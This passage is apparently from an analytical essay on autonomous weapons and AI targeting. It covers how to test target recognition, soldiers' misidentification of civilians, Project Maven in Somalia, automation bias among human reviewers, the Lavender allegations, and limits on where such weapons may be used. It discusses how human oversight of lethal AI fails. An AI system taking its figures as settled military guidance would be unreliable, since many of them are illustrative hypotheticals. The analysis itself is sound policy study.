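| 299 | below 1% | 2 |
| 2,995 | below 0.1% | 0.2 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1 per cent claim from 299 to 473. A manufacturer who starts again after a failure and reports only the run without failures has shown very little. As Sparrow concedes, no number of trials can prove that a system is perfect, because one that has never failed may fail next time.

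The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If ten volunteers each raise their hands 30 times, the result is closer to ten trials than to 300. The drone that read hand signals almost perfectly within one recording session did clearly worse in new ones. Similarly, 300 successes in daylight are little evidence of how well a system works in smoke. Testing five situations in three kinds of visibility, with 300 trials for each combination, takes 4,500 trials, or 45,000 if the target error rate is 0.1 per cent. Strictly, all of these trials have to be repeated after every software update. The American research organisation CNA (2018) expects ordinary military testing to be unsuited to systems that keep changing after delivery, which is a good reason to freeze the software while it is in use.

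### What to put in the trials

In a field test, the weapon would carry no explosive and would record the moment at which it would have struck. Actors could stage cases such as these:

| Condition | What the actors do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Panic | Scatter after a bang, carry loads or children, freeze, double back | No strike |
| Partial surrender | Raise one hand, keep a slung rifle, reach out of a doorway, hesitate halfway | No strike before the movement is complete, and none if it ends in surrender |
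| Wounds | Lie still, crawl towards the weapon, let one arm hang | No strike on anyone out of the fight |
| Groups | Three of ten surrender while the others fight on, and their paths cross | No strike on or near the three |
| Poor visibility | Repeat all of this in smoke, at dusk and from steeply above | The same, or a refusal to strike anyone |

The test also needs actors playing fighters who reload, crouch and take aim, because otherwise a weapon that never fires would pass. Some actors should surrender six seconds before impact, others three seconds or one, since a weapon may respond in time to a surrender at six seconds but not at one. Lawyers would have to settle the doubtful cases, such as the hand in the doorway, before anyone sees the results. Staged panic is a weak substitute for real panic, so testers would also want combat video that the manufacturer has never had.

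Soldiers should judge the same footage. Rested soldiers with time to look would give an estimate of Sparrow's second standard, and tired soldiers under time pressure would give one closer to the first. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller call for a similar comparison. For each legal rule, researchers would list the mental tasks involved, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them, estimate how far each could improve, and identify the situations in which each does better. They favour giving the machines a chance, but acknowledge that no systematic comparison exists.

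### How soldiers do

The best public evidence on how soldiers misidentify civilians comes from Afghanistan. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who called the Barisha strike misidentification, wrote CNA's 2018 review of American operations. In it, he attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, meaning that troops attacked civilians they took for fighters.

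On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week. None of the people wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others in a group aged 6 to 17, so the soldiers had evidently miscounted them as well. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry it.

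In another of CNA's cases, a sniper killed a farmer who climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. CNA also reports that the helicopter pilots in the Uruzgan strike stopped firing when they saw that people running from the vehicles wore the bright colours typical of Afghan women's clothes. This was too late for most of the victims, but a weapon that no longer re-checked its target would have continued the attack.

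Soldiers misidentify even people they badly want to spare. During major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties.

None of this evidence gives an error rate, so nobody can yet put a number on Sparrow's first standard. "Half of casualties" is a share of the mistakes, and nobody counted how often soldiers looked at a civilian and correctly held their fire, which must have happened far more often. A machine that wrongly attacked one civilian in 100 might sound better than the soldiers in Kunar but be much worse than soldiers in general.

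The human record can also improve. From 2009 the coalition in Afghanistan planned operations with more attention to civilians and worked out beforehand what normal activity looked like. Civilian casualties from coalition forces fell over time, with no apparent harm to the missions or the troops. A fair comparison would be between the machine and soldiers who follow those procedures. CNA recommends comparing the rates of mistaken attacks, and suggests that using autonomous weapons might count among the precautions the law requires if they had the lower rate.

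### Three hostages in Gaza City

The Israel Defense Forces' own inquiry, *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), describes how Israeli soldiers killed three Israeli hostages, Yotam Haim, Samar Talalka and Alon Shamriz, in the Shejaiya district on 15 December 2023. The three had probably escaped after their captors died in a battle. They were walking shirtless, and one was waving a white cloth as a flag. A soldier with a limited view took them for a threat and fired, killing two.

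Haim fled into a building, and commanders ordered their men to hold fire. About 15 minutes later the battalion commander heard cries for help in Hebrew, repeated the order and called to him to come out. When he did, two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot and killed him.

People chose the targets, and a machine's role was at most to film signs on a nearby building the day before, when a drone recorded the words "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages". Troops had also found a note asking for help and heard cries of "hostages" from inside a building during a firefight. Each time they suspected a trap, because Hamas had lured soldiers into ambushes before. Someone who already expects deception can mistake a more convincing plea for a better trap, and then no plea could persuade him.

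The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, concluded that the army could have prevented the killings. The men had not moved threateningly and had shown a white flag, so the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing. He found no malice, and *Battalion chief told hostage to approach* (Fabian, 2023) reported that the army did not expect to dismiss or try anyone. A machine that shot the same three men would have met Sparrow's first standard, because it would have matched the soldiers who were there, but it would have failed the second, by Halevi's account of what those soldiers should have done.

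### The case that machines will do better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, and that using them might then be morally required. As Trabucco and Heller summarise his reasons, a robot can wait where a frightened soldier would shoot, and it will have sensors that surpass human sight. It feels no hatred, fear or exhaustion, and it is not prone to *scenario fulfilment*, the habit of discarding information that contradicts what one expects. It can also combine information from more sources, and faster, than a person can, and report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

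Several of these reasons fit the recorded cases well. Scenario fulfilment fairly describes what happened in Uruzgan, Kunar and Shejaiya. Trabucco and Heller also cite an experiment in which people who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands, a bias that a drone's camera presumably lacks.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives the fullest version of the argument. He thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his feelings. He retells the story of the mother and the children with toy guns, adding a recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just watched a friend die. Heller concedes that a person is better than a machine at recognising children's play, but argues that this soldier may well shoot the children anyway.

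He also gives little weight to the objection about false surrenders. Soldiers can't reliably detect them either, he argues, or fighters would have stopped trying them long ago. He would rather have people certify a weapon before use than control it in battle, where they make mistakes of their own. People can program and approve a weapon while rested, unhurried and out of danger. CNA's evidence gives this some support, since the coalition in Afghanistan reduced harm partly by making decisions earlier and in calmer conditions, though its soldiers still looked at the target before they fired.

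Heller's comparison idealises the machines. He compares soldiers at their worst with machines as he expects them to become, and some of his evidence for the machines comes from much easier settings. One product he cites sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, with 94.78 per cent accuracy. Another recognises certain types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty, and according to Trabucco and Heller it screens people passing through a doorway or turnstile. An error rate of 5 per cent is impressive in a shop or a lobby, but the same rate produced the ten deaths in the example above, and software that identifies people's actions does far worse on footage shot from steeply overhead.

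Heller also moves between two of Sparrow's standards. He says that even critics accept "at least as well as human soldiers" as the test, but the critics he cites mean a "competent and conscientious" soldier, or one who does what others may reasonably expect of him. That is a higher standard than the exhausted recruit, and showing that real soldiers often fail to meet it doesn't show that a machine will meet it.

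A model whose training data was half fighters also does something very close to assuming that people are fighters, even without fear or fatigue. This weakens Trabucco and Heller's claim that an autonomous weapon won't make that assumption just because it is operating in a combat area.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist on the other side of the debate, gives three reasons why machines can't tell fighters from civilians. He doubts that their sensors can detect much more than the presence of a human being, he points out that the law has no definition of a civilian that anyone could turn into code, and he thinks common-sense reasoning is probably beyond computation. The last reason has become less convincing, and progress since Heller wrote has mostly favored Heller's side, but Sharkey's point about the law still holds.

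Arkin and Heller may well prove right about some tasks, such as noticing a white flag in clear view without panicking. So far they have shown that soldiers are fallible, but only trials can establish whether a particular weapon is less fallible on a crowded street.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Evidence from real operations is scarce. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Project Maven reached Baledogle airbase there. At most the software flagged targets for people, and which strikes it contributed to remains secret. Airwars collects reports of strikes and civilian harm, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays its counts from The Intercept's version:

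| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for roughly 19 of the 79 deaths. The change from one strike in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance alone, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

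Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump issued a directive designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government has not published the directive's full text, according to the Mail & Guardian. Strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), US Africa Command gave another reason for the extra strikes, which was that its local partners had become more capable.

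Looser rules could have caused more misidentification even without software. Amnesty International concluded in 2019 that they did, though Africa Command rejected all of Amnesty's findings (The Intercept, 2019). In a 2018 strike, a task force mistook a woman and a child for one adult man and killed both, according to a Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept (2023). The investigators found that the task force had followed standard procedure. No public evidence shows whether Maven played any part.

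The first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes with less than 10 per cent, according to Katrina Manson's book, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since Maven's engineers had first trained the models on drone footage from there. Maven may also have increased the number of strikes by working as its makers intended and finding more targets faster.

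Shabibi rightly concludes that there is no evidence of reduced harm. But the counts don't show that Maven caused the rise, and he accepts that other factors contributed. To separate the software's effect from that of the rules, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in similar places.

Repeating the exercise for today's much better software will be harder. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

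## Why a human reviewer may miss the error

Armies usually answer critics of targeting software by saying that a person approves each strike. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* reports that the head of US Central Command says humans make the final decisions. Approval protects people only if the reviewer notices the software's mistake and is willing to overrule it. Reviewers can fail to do so for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

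### Advice from a robot that was guessing

People tend to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that this bias can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because no alert appeared. A reviewer might approve a strike on a shopkeeper because the software labelled him a fighter, or overlook a man with his hands up because the software hadn't flagged his surrender.

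Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which people decided whether to fire a simulated drone's missile. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, for as long as they wanted. They had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. After a robot gave its opinion, they chose again, heard another comment from the robot, and decided whether to fire.

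The robot disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, regardless of what the photographs showed or whether the participant was right. Participants didn't know this, though the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Before the task, the researchers showed them images of children and of the wreckage left by a drone strike, and explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. Participants didn't learn during the task whether their answers were correct.

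In the first experiment, about half of the students were in a room with a life-sized humanoid robot, and the rest saw it projected on a screen. The second tested American adults online with three virtual robots: the humanoid, a talking machine with cameras, and the same machine giving its answers as text.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
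| First choices that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Choices kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Choices reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Firing decisions that went against the first choice when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

UC Merced's own summary, *Study* (2024), rounds this to about 70 per cent right at first and 50 per cent after the advice. The drop comes from the rounds in which the robot disagreed, since people almost never changed their answer when it agreed. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even with the version that only displayed text, people reversed their answers 65 per cent of the time. The robot's agreement also raised people's confidence by about 16 points out of 100, although its advice was random and gave them no reason to be more confident.

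The participants who deferred to the robot were already unsure, and it is reasonable for someone unsure of his memory to listen to a partner who may have seen more clearly. They also could not easily have noticed that the robot's answers were random. It disagreed with them in six of the 12 rounds, while a robot that was right 80 per cent of the time would have disagreed in four or five with a person who was right 70 per cent of the time.

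Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures. It tested memory, whereas a reviewer with live video can look again. But participants deferred to the adviser because the image was ambiguous, they did not know how reliable the adviser was, and they were not told the outcome. A reviewer judging a distant running figure often works under all three conditions.

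### How many people the reviewer saves

Suppose software wrongly flags 100 protected people. A reviewer who judges each one independently and is right 70 per cent of the time stops 70 of the strikes. Another reviewer is just as perceptive, but gives way in two thirds of his disagreements with the software. He starts with the same 70 correct judgements and sticks to only a third of them:

100 × 0.70 × 1/3 ≈ 23 people saved

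The other 30 die in both cases because the reviewer took them for fighters from the start and the flag gave him no reason to reconsider.

The calculation uses percentages from a memory game. It assumes that a strike needs the reviewer's approval, that he is as accurate on the people the software got wrong as on everyone else, and that he gives way to the software equally often whether he is right or wrong. The last assumption probably makes 23 too low, since Holbrook and colleagues found that people gave up correct first choices less readily than wrong ones, and "ally" less readily than "enemy".

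If first choices were as accurate in the rounds where the robot later disagreed as they were overall, a rough estimate from the published averages is that the students were right at first and kept their choice in about 34 of every 100 disagreements. The online adults did so in about 20. In both groups, most of the protection that an independent reviewer would have given was lost.

### Who gives way

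Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Respondents' answers also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general, and how competent the researchers had said the adviser was.

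If the pattern carries over to armies, a short course on a new targeting system could do harm. It might make wary soldiers overconfident and end before they learn enough to correct this.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm more closely matched its reliability. This result is encouraging, and training may well explain it, because every cadet learns about military technology and AI.

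It is still a survey, and the cadets took it voluntarily for a little course credit, spent a median of 12 minutes on it and were in no danger. The public's answers also date from 2023 or earlier, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from the cadets having had two more years of experience with AI in general. Experiments on experienced targeting officers who are tired and under time pressure would be far more informative, and Kahn and colleagues describe the research on soldiers as limited.

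Good software can make reviewers less alert to its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a program wrongly flags 100 people and its wary reviewers catch 70 of the errors, so 30 people die. Engineers improve the program until it wrongly flags only 20, but reviewers have come to trust it and now catch only two, so 18 people die. That is fewer than 30, but an army that assumed its reviewers would stay as alert would have expected six deaths.

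### Too little time

A reviewer who has only a few seconds may not form his own opinion. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a person who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire, and has seconds to confirm a target that the system has already detected, tracked and classified. The article warns that clicking to confirm may become a ritual.

The best-known allegation of hurried human review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Intelligence officers told the outlets that they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

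The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that decisions took seconds was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

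Both explanations can be true, because a commander who accepts lower confidence adds names to the list and leaves less time to review each one. Nobody has published records of how long reviewers took. But if the officers' description is right, the purpose of the check was a bigger problem than its length. If 95 of 100 wrongly flagged people are men, confirming that the target is male can save at most five of them, however long the reviewer takes.

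### Too many cases

Fatigue is one of the Pentagon's reasons for using the software. Stanley (2026) recalled in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee that the volume of drone video and the effects of human fatigue made the work an ideal problem for Project Maven. Software that searches hours of video of empty desert spares analysts a miserable job, but somebody has to check the detections it produces.

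Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. Much of the reduction must have come from clerical work that can be cut without harm. But if the number of targets stays the same and the staff shrinks by a factor of 100, each remaining person is responsible for 100 times as many targets. A reviewer who works an eight-hour shift without a break has nearly five minutes per flag if there are 100 flags, and about 29 seconds if there are 1,000.

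### The same poor picture

The earlier calculation assumed that the reviewer was 70 per cent accurate on all images, including those the software misread. In practice, a steep angle or a cloud of smoke makes an image harder for both the software and the reviewer to interpret, so the software's mistakes are concentrated in the images that people also find hardest.

Suppose 1,000 protected people come into view, 800 of them clearly and 200 poorly. The software wrongly flags 20 of those seen clearly and 80 of those seen poorly. The reviewer is right about 75 per cent of the people he sees clearly and 50 per cent of the others, or 70 per cent overall. Of the 100 people wrongly flagged, he recognises 55 as protected (15 seen clearly and 40 seen poorly), fewer than the 70 his overall accuracy would suggest. If he then defers to the software in two-thirds of those 55 cases, he saves about 18 people.

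### A label that shapes what the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees a box labelled "armed" around a man will probably look for the weapon first and mistake an ambiguous line beside his body for a rifle. Similarly, the passengers at Uruzgan were described as "military-age males" before anyone had seen a gun. The reviewer also pays less attention to people without boxes, including any child the detector missed.

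The label can also make the reviewer count the same evidence twice. In the town where one person in 20 is a fighter, a flag that multiplies the odds by 19 raises the chance that a flagged man is a fighter to 50 per cent. If the reviewer opens the video, sees the same rifle-like shape that triggered the flag and multiplies by 19 again, he will be 95 per cent sure when the chance is still about 50 per cent. To be more certain, the reviewer would need evidence the software had not used, such as the sound of the man's voice or a view of the street a minute earlier.

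### Lost communications

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the difficulties of working with robots in war. When bandwidth is limited, a drone sends fewer or more heavily compressed frames, so a remote reviewer may have a worse picture than the software on board.

Because of delays, an operator may recognise a surrender too late to stop the attack. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the operator needs two seconds to recognise raised hands and press a button, the command takes another quarter of a second to return, and the drone needs one second to turn away. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers about 88 metres in those 3.5 seconds. If a man surrenders when the drone is closer than that, even an attentive operator cannot save him.

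When the signal fails altogether, the weapon does what its designers or users chose in advance. It may break off the attack, or it may continue towards the target that a person last approved, with nobody able to stop it. Jamming gives armies a strong motive to have the weapon continue.

Hepworth and colleagues think demands for human control assume too much close supervision. They would have commanders set a robot's purpose and limits and then let it act, as they do with trusted subordinates. This is a sensible plan for when the communications link breaks. But unlike a human subordinate, a drone with a short list of recognised actions can't accept a surrender that its orders never mentioned.

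### Pressure not to refuse

Over time, a reviewer hears much more about being too cautious than about being too trusting. If he refuses a strike and the man goes on to kill soldiers, his colleagues will know about it. If he approves a strike and the man was a shopkeeper, the army may record the dead man as a fighter, as it did at Barisha.

Kahn and colleagues, however, cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This should make it easier for a reviewer to refuse a strike, but only if approving it requires an act. If the weapon fires unless somebody intervenes, letting it fire is the inaction that draws less blame.

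Designers can unintentionally pressure reviewers to approve strikes. The robot in Holbrook's experiments sometimes responded to a participant who held fire with "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?" The remark was meant to make the robot seem lifelike. A targeting program that requires a written reason for every refusal but not for approvals would create similar pressure.

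The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how an organisation can make it normal for operators to accept a system's output. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate incident, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification of friendly aircraft. The established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse.

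In the Tornado case, the software flagged the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew fired. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. It is less clear how far the second crew actively chose to fire.

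### The Vincennes

A human reviewer can also misread correct data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter jet, and some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recordings showed the plane climbing.

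Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. They use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a machine that is more reliable than they are. "Aversion" may be too deliberate a word. The system showed the plane's movement correctly, but men who expected an attack misread a screen or misheard each other, the error spread through the room, and the crew killed the passengers.

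Teaching reviewers to distrust machines will not prevent every error. A crew that had trusted the altitude reading more would have had a reason to hold fire.

### The case for keeping the reviewer

A reviewer who saves only 23 people in 100 is still worth having if the weapon would otherwise kill all 100. If a strike needs both the software's flag and the reviewer's approval, adding a reviewer can only remove strikes.

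Ukrainian pilots spared Ruslan Anitin after watching him plead from a trench, and the helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw women's clothing. Many similar cases have probably gone unreported, since a refused strike leaves no body and prompts no inquiry. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were reluctant to give up an answer of "ally", which suggests that reviewers resist bad advice to shoot somewhat more than bad advice to hold fire.

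This argument holds only if the software stays the same when a reviewer is added. Commanders who believe that a person will catch the errors may accept a lower threshold for flagging people. If the program then wrongly flags 130 people instead of 100, and the reviewer saves 23 per cent of them, about 100 die, the same number as with the stricter threshold and no reviewer. Adding a reviewer is therefore a poor reason to relax any other safeguard.

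### The dispute in Washington

On 16 September 2026 Congress's human rights commission held a hearing on military AI. The notice for it, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two smaller research bodies. As Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported, they told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. (The war with Iran formed the background, including the missile strike on a school in Minab, which was an error about a building and not about anyone's behaviour.)

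Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require a human to make the final decision to use lethal force, the safeguard the witnesses doubted. A tired officer who approves the software's flag in two seconds would seem to satisfy that requirement. The House's draft defence bill would extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to the earlier stage of mission planning, amid concern about AI-generated target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

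Small Wars Journal shares the witnesses' doubts about the final click but draws a different conclusion. It questions whether another person must repeat the judgement in the last second if commanders have already set the place, time, kind of target and confidence threshold. That may not be needed for a strike on a radar station. But a person can surrender after the planning is over, and only a check made close to the strike can take account of that.

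An expert statement published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rejects the idea that a human in the system is automatically a failsafe. It calls for training, certification, regular exercises and engineers working alongside military units. On this view, a state that won't pay for these has already delegated the decision to the machine, whatever its official policy. That is a little too strong, since even an untrained reviewer stops some strikes. But good review is expensive, and an army can avoid the expense if it is required only to have a human approve strikes.

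### Designing a better review

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. The idea is sound but insufficient, because participants in their own study committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

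The first judgement would have to count for something. An army could record it and forbid the strike if the reviewer's first answer was "protected", unless new evidence arrives. Suppose the software flags 1,000 people, of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are protected, and the reviewer is right about 70 per cent of each group:

| | Reviewer gives way in two thirds of disagreements | First judgement is binding |
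|---|---|---|
| Protected people saved, of 100 | 23 | 70 |
| Fighters spared, of 900 | 90 | 270 |

The binding rule saves 47 more protected people and spares 180 more fighters, or about four fighters for each extra person saved. An army that considers killing a protected person 19 times as bad as sparing a fighter should readily accept that. An army that resists the rule either values protected people much less than that or relies on reviewers who are much worse than 70 per cent.

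Evidence from a separate source can reveal errors that the software and the reviewer share. A second drone at a lower angle might show an arm that the first could not, and a patrol might know that a house is a bakery. Getting this evidence requires another aircraft or another phone call. A second analyst adds much less if they watch the same video with the same label on it, because they aren't working from separate evidence.

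A minimum review time is easy to write into a rule, but it is a weak safeguard by itself. Holbrook's participants had no deadline and still deferred to the machine. Waiting helps when new information will arrive. It probably would have over Iraq, where the Tornado's path was about to change, and it will when a man is halfway through laying down his rifle. The minimum would have to be short where soldiers are in immediate danger, so any rule needs separate limits for defending troops and for hunting people who pose no immediate threat.

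A weapon that defaults to not firing cancels the strike if the operator doesn't respond, the link breaks or a timer expires. For attacks on people, this is probably the easiest safeguard to add, and it prevents every death that happens because nobody pressed a button in time. A ship can't use this default when defending itself against missiles. The default also wouldn't have saved the passengers on Flight 655, because the attackers fired on purpose.

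Finally, supervisors can mix in test cases with known answers, as airport security services do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray screens. If 20 of 1,000 flags are wrong, a reviewer sees only one error in every 50 cases and gets used to approving. Adding 90 staged errors raises the share to about one in ten and increases the workload by only 9 per cent. The tests also let the army measure how often each reviewer misses an error, and they give reviewers feedback that real strikes seldom provide.

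The staged cases have to look like real ones, with the same smoke and steep angles, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests instead of the errors. A reviewer who half suspects that the man on the screen is an actor may also approve the strike less carefully, so supervisors should treat every wrong approval in a test as seriously as a death.

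## Limits on where and against whom such systems are used

Recognition software and human reviewers both have to interpret a person's behaviour correctly. An army can also avoid using autonomous weapons where misreading that behaviour could kill someone. According to the ICRC, armies already typically use them only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in.

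### Only military objects

The ICRC wants a treaty that would let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, fighter jets, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only temporarily, because of where they are or how an army uses them. A hotel is a lawful target while troops are staying in it. So is a civilian truck while soldiers are using it, but the truck's shape doesn't show whether soldiers are still using it.

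A weapon that strikes only tanks won't mistake a running shopkeeper for a target, though it can still kill him if he is running past a tank. It can also kill a tank crew who have climbed out to surrender and are standing beside it. The restriction prevents the army from using the weapon against infantry and ordinary trucks, which do much of an enemy's fighting and transport.

Sparrow examines narrower versions of such limits, which John Canning promoted early in the American debate. If autonomous weapons attacked only unmanned machines, there would be nobody to surrender, but armies would have little reason to build them. Under another version, they could attack only the enemy's weapons, or use only non-lethal force. Canning imagined robots cutting up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow answers that anything powerful enough to disable a gun may kill the gunner, and that rubber bullets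 can kill too.

A third version would allow attacks only on troops who are firing. This would protect both the shopkeeper and the man with his hands up, since neither is shooting. Sparrow expects enemy troops to stop firing whenever such a weapon comes near, which they may lawfully do. The weapon could then stop their fire just by circling overhead, but it couldn't attack troops moving into position. This would seriously limit an attacking army, but matter less to one that wants a drone to protect a patrol. The rule still wouldn't save a man who fires and then drops his rifle a second before impact, or a shopkeeper shooting at looters.

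### Empty places, small areas and short times

A weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers doesn't endanger civilians if it is used where no civilians are present. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the examples of a tank formation in remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. They add that the weapon's range or programming must keep it within the area, and that it arguably needs a time limit too, since few areas stay free of civilians indefinitely.

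Keeping such weapons away from civilians rules out most towns, where armies often most want to use them. It also does not protect soldiers who surrender in places without civilians, such as the Iraqis who tried to give up in the desert in 1991 while American tanks filled in their trenches.

Limits on area and time reduce the number of people who can wander into the weapon's path. Suppose that in an evacuated zone, one civilian enters each square kilometre every ten hours on average. The number a weapon can expect to meet is the area times the hours times 0.1. If people arrive independently, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is that expected number:

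| Area searched | Time | Civilians expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 2 | 86% |
| 10 km² | 30 minutes | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 km² | 2 hours | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 km² | 30 minutes | 0.05 | 5% |

An army that limits a weapon to searching a small area for a short time has to know roughly where the enemy is, so it loses much of the benefit of a weapon that can search for itself. Short flights protect civilians only if somebody checks the area before each one. Four half-hour flights in a row, with no checks in between, expose civilians to as much danger as one two-hour flight.

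The ICRC would also limit how many strikes a weapon can make. This would restrict how many times the weapon could repeat a mistake, though it wouldn't make the mistake less likely.

### Permission and the ability to abort

Requiring human permission for each strike saves people only if the reviewer recognises that they are protected and refuses to attack. Sparrow points out that the weapon must refer every strike to a human, because one that refers only doubtful cases won't refer a surrender that it has failed to detect.

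A person can approve a strike only with a working radio link and enough time to decide. Armies want autonomous weapons largely because the weapons can work without either. Schmitt and Thurnher expected the United States to stop having a person approve each strike for these reasons, and because remote control takes a lot of staff. They cite an estimate that operating one Predator drone takes at least 55 people.

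An operator who can abort a strike can save people who surrender or walk into view after launch, if he notices them in time. Aborting requires a radio link, which the enemy may jam or trace. The law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The ICRC argues that a weapon's speed doesn't excuse its user from this duty. The attacker may have to use a slower weapon that allows a person to intervene, if one is available and practical. Where supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself.

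### Tight and long leashes

Sparrow says an autonomous weapon is on a *tight leash* if it strikes soon after release and chooses among a few targets that its user can see at launch. A weapon on a *long leash* may travel or search for a long time, or choose among many targets that nobody has looked at.

A missile with a 20-second flight, fired at three tanks in plain view, is tightly constrained even if it picks which tank to hit. A drone that searches for two hours for anyone who matches the profile of an armed man is much less constrained.

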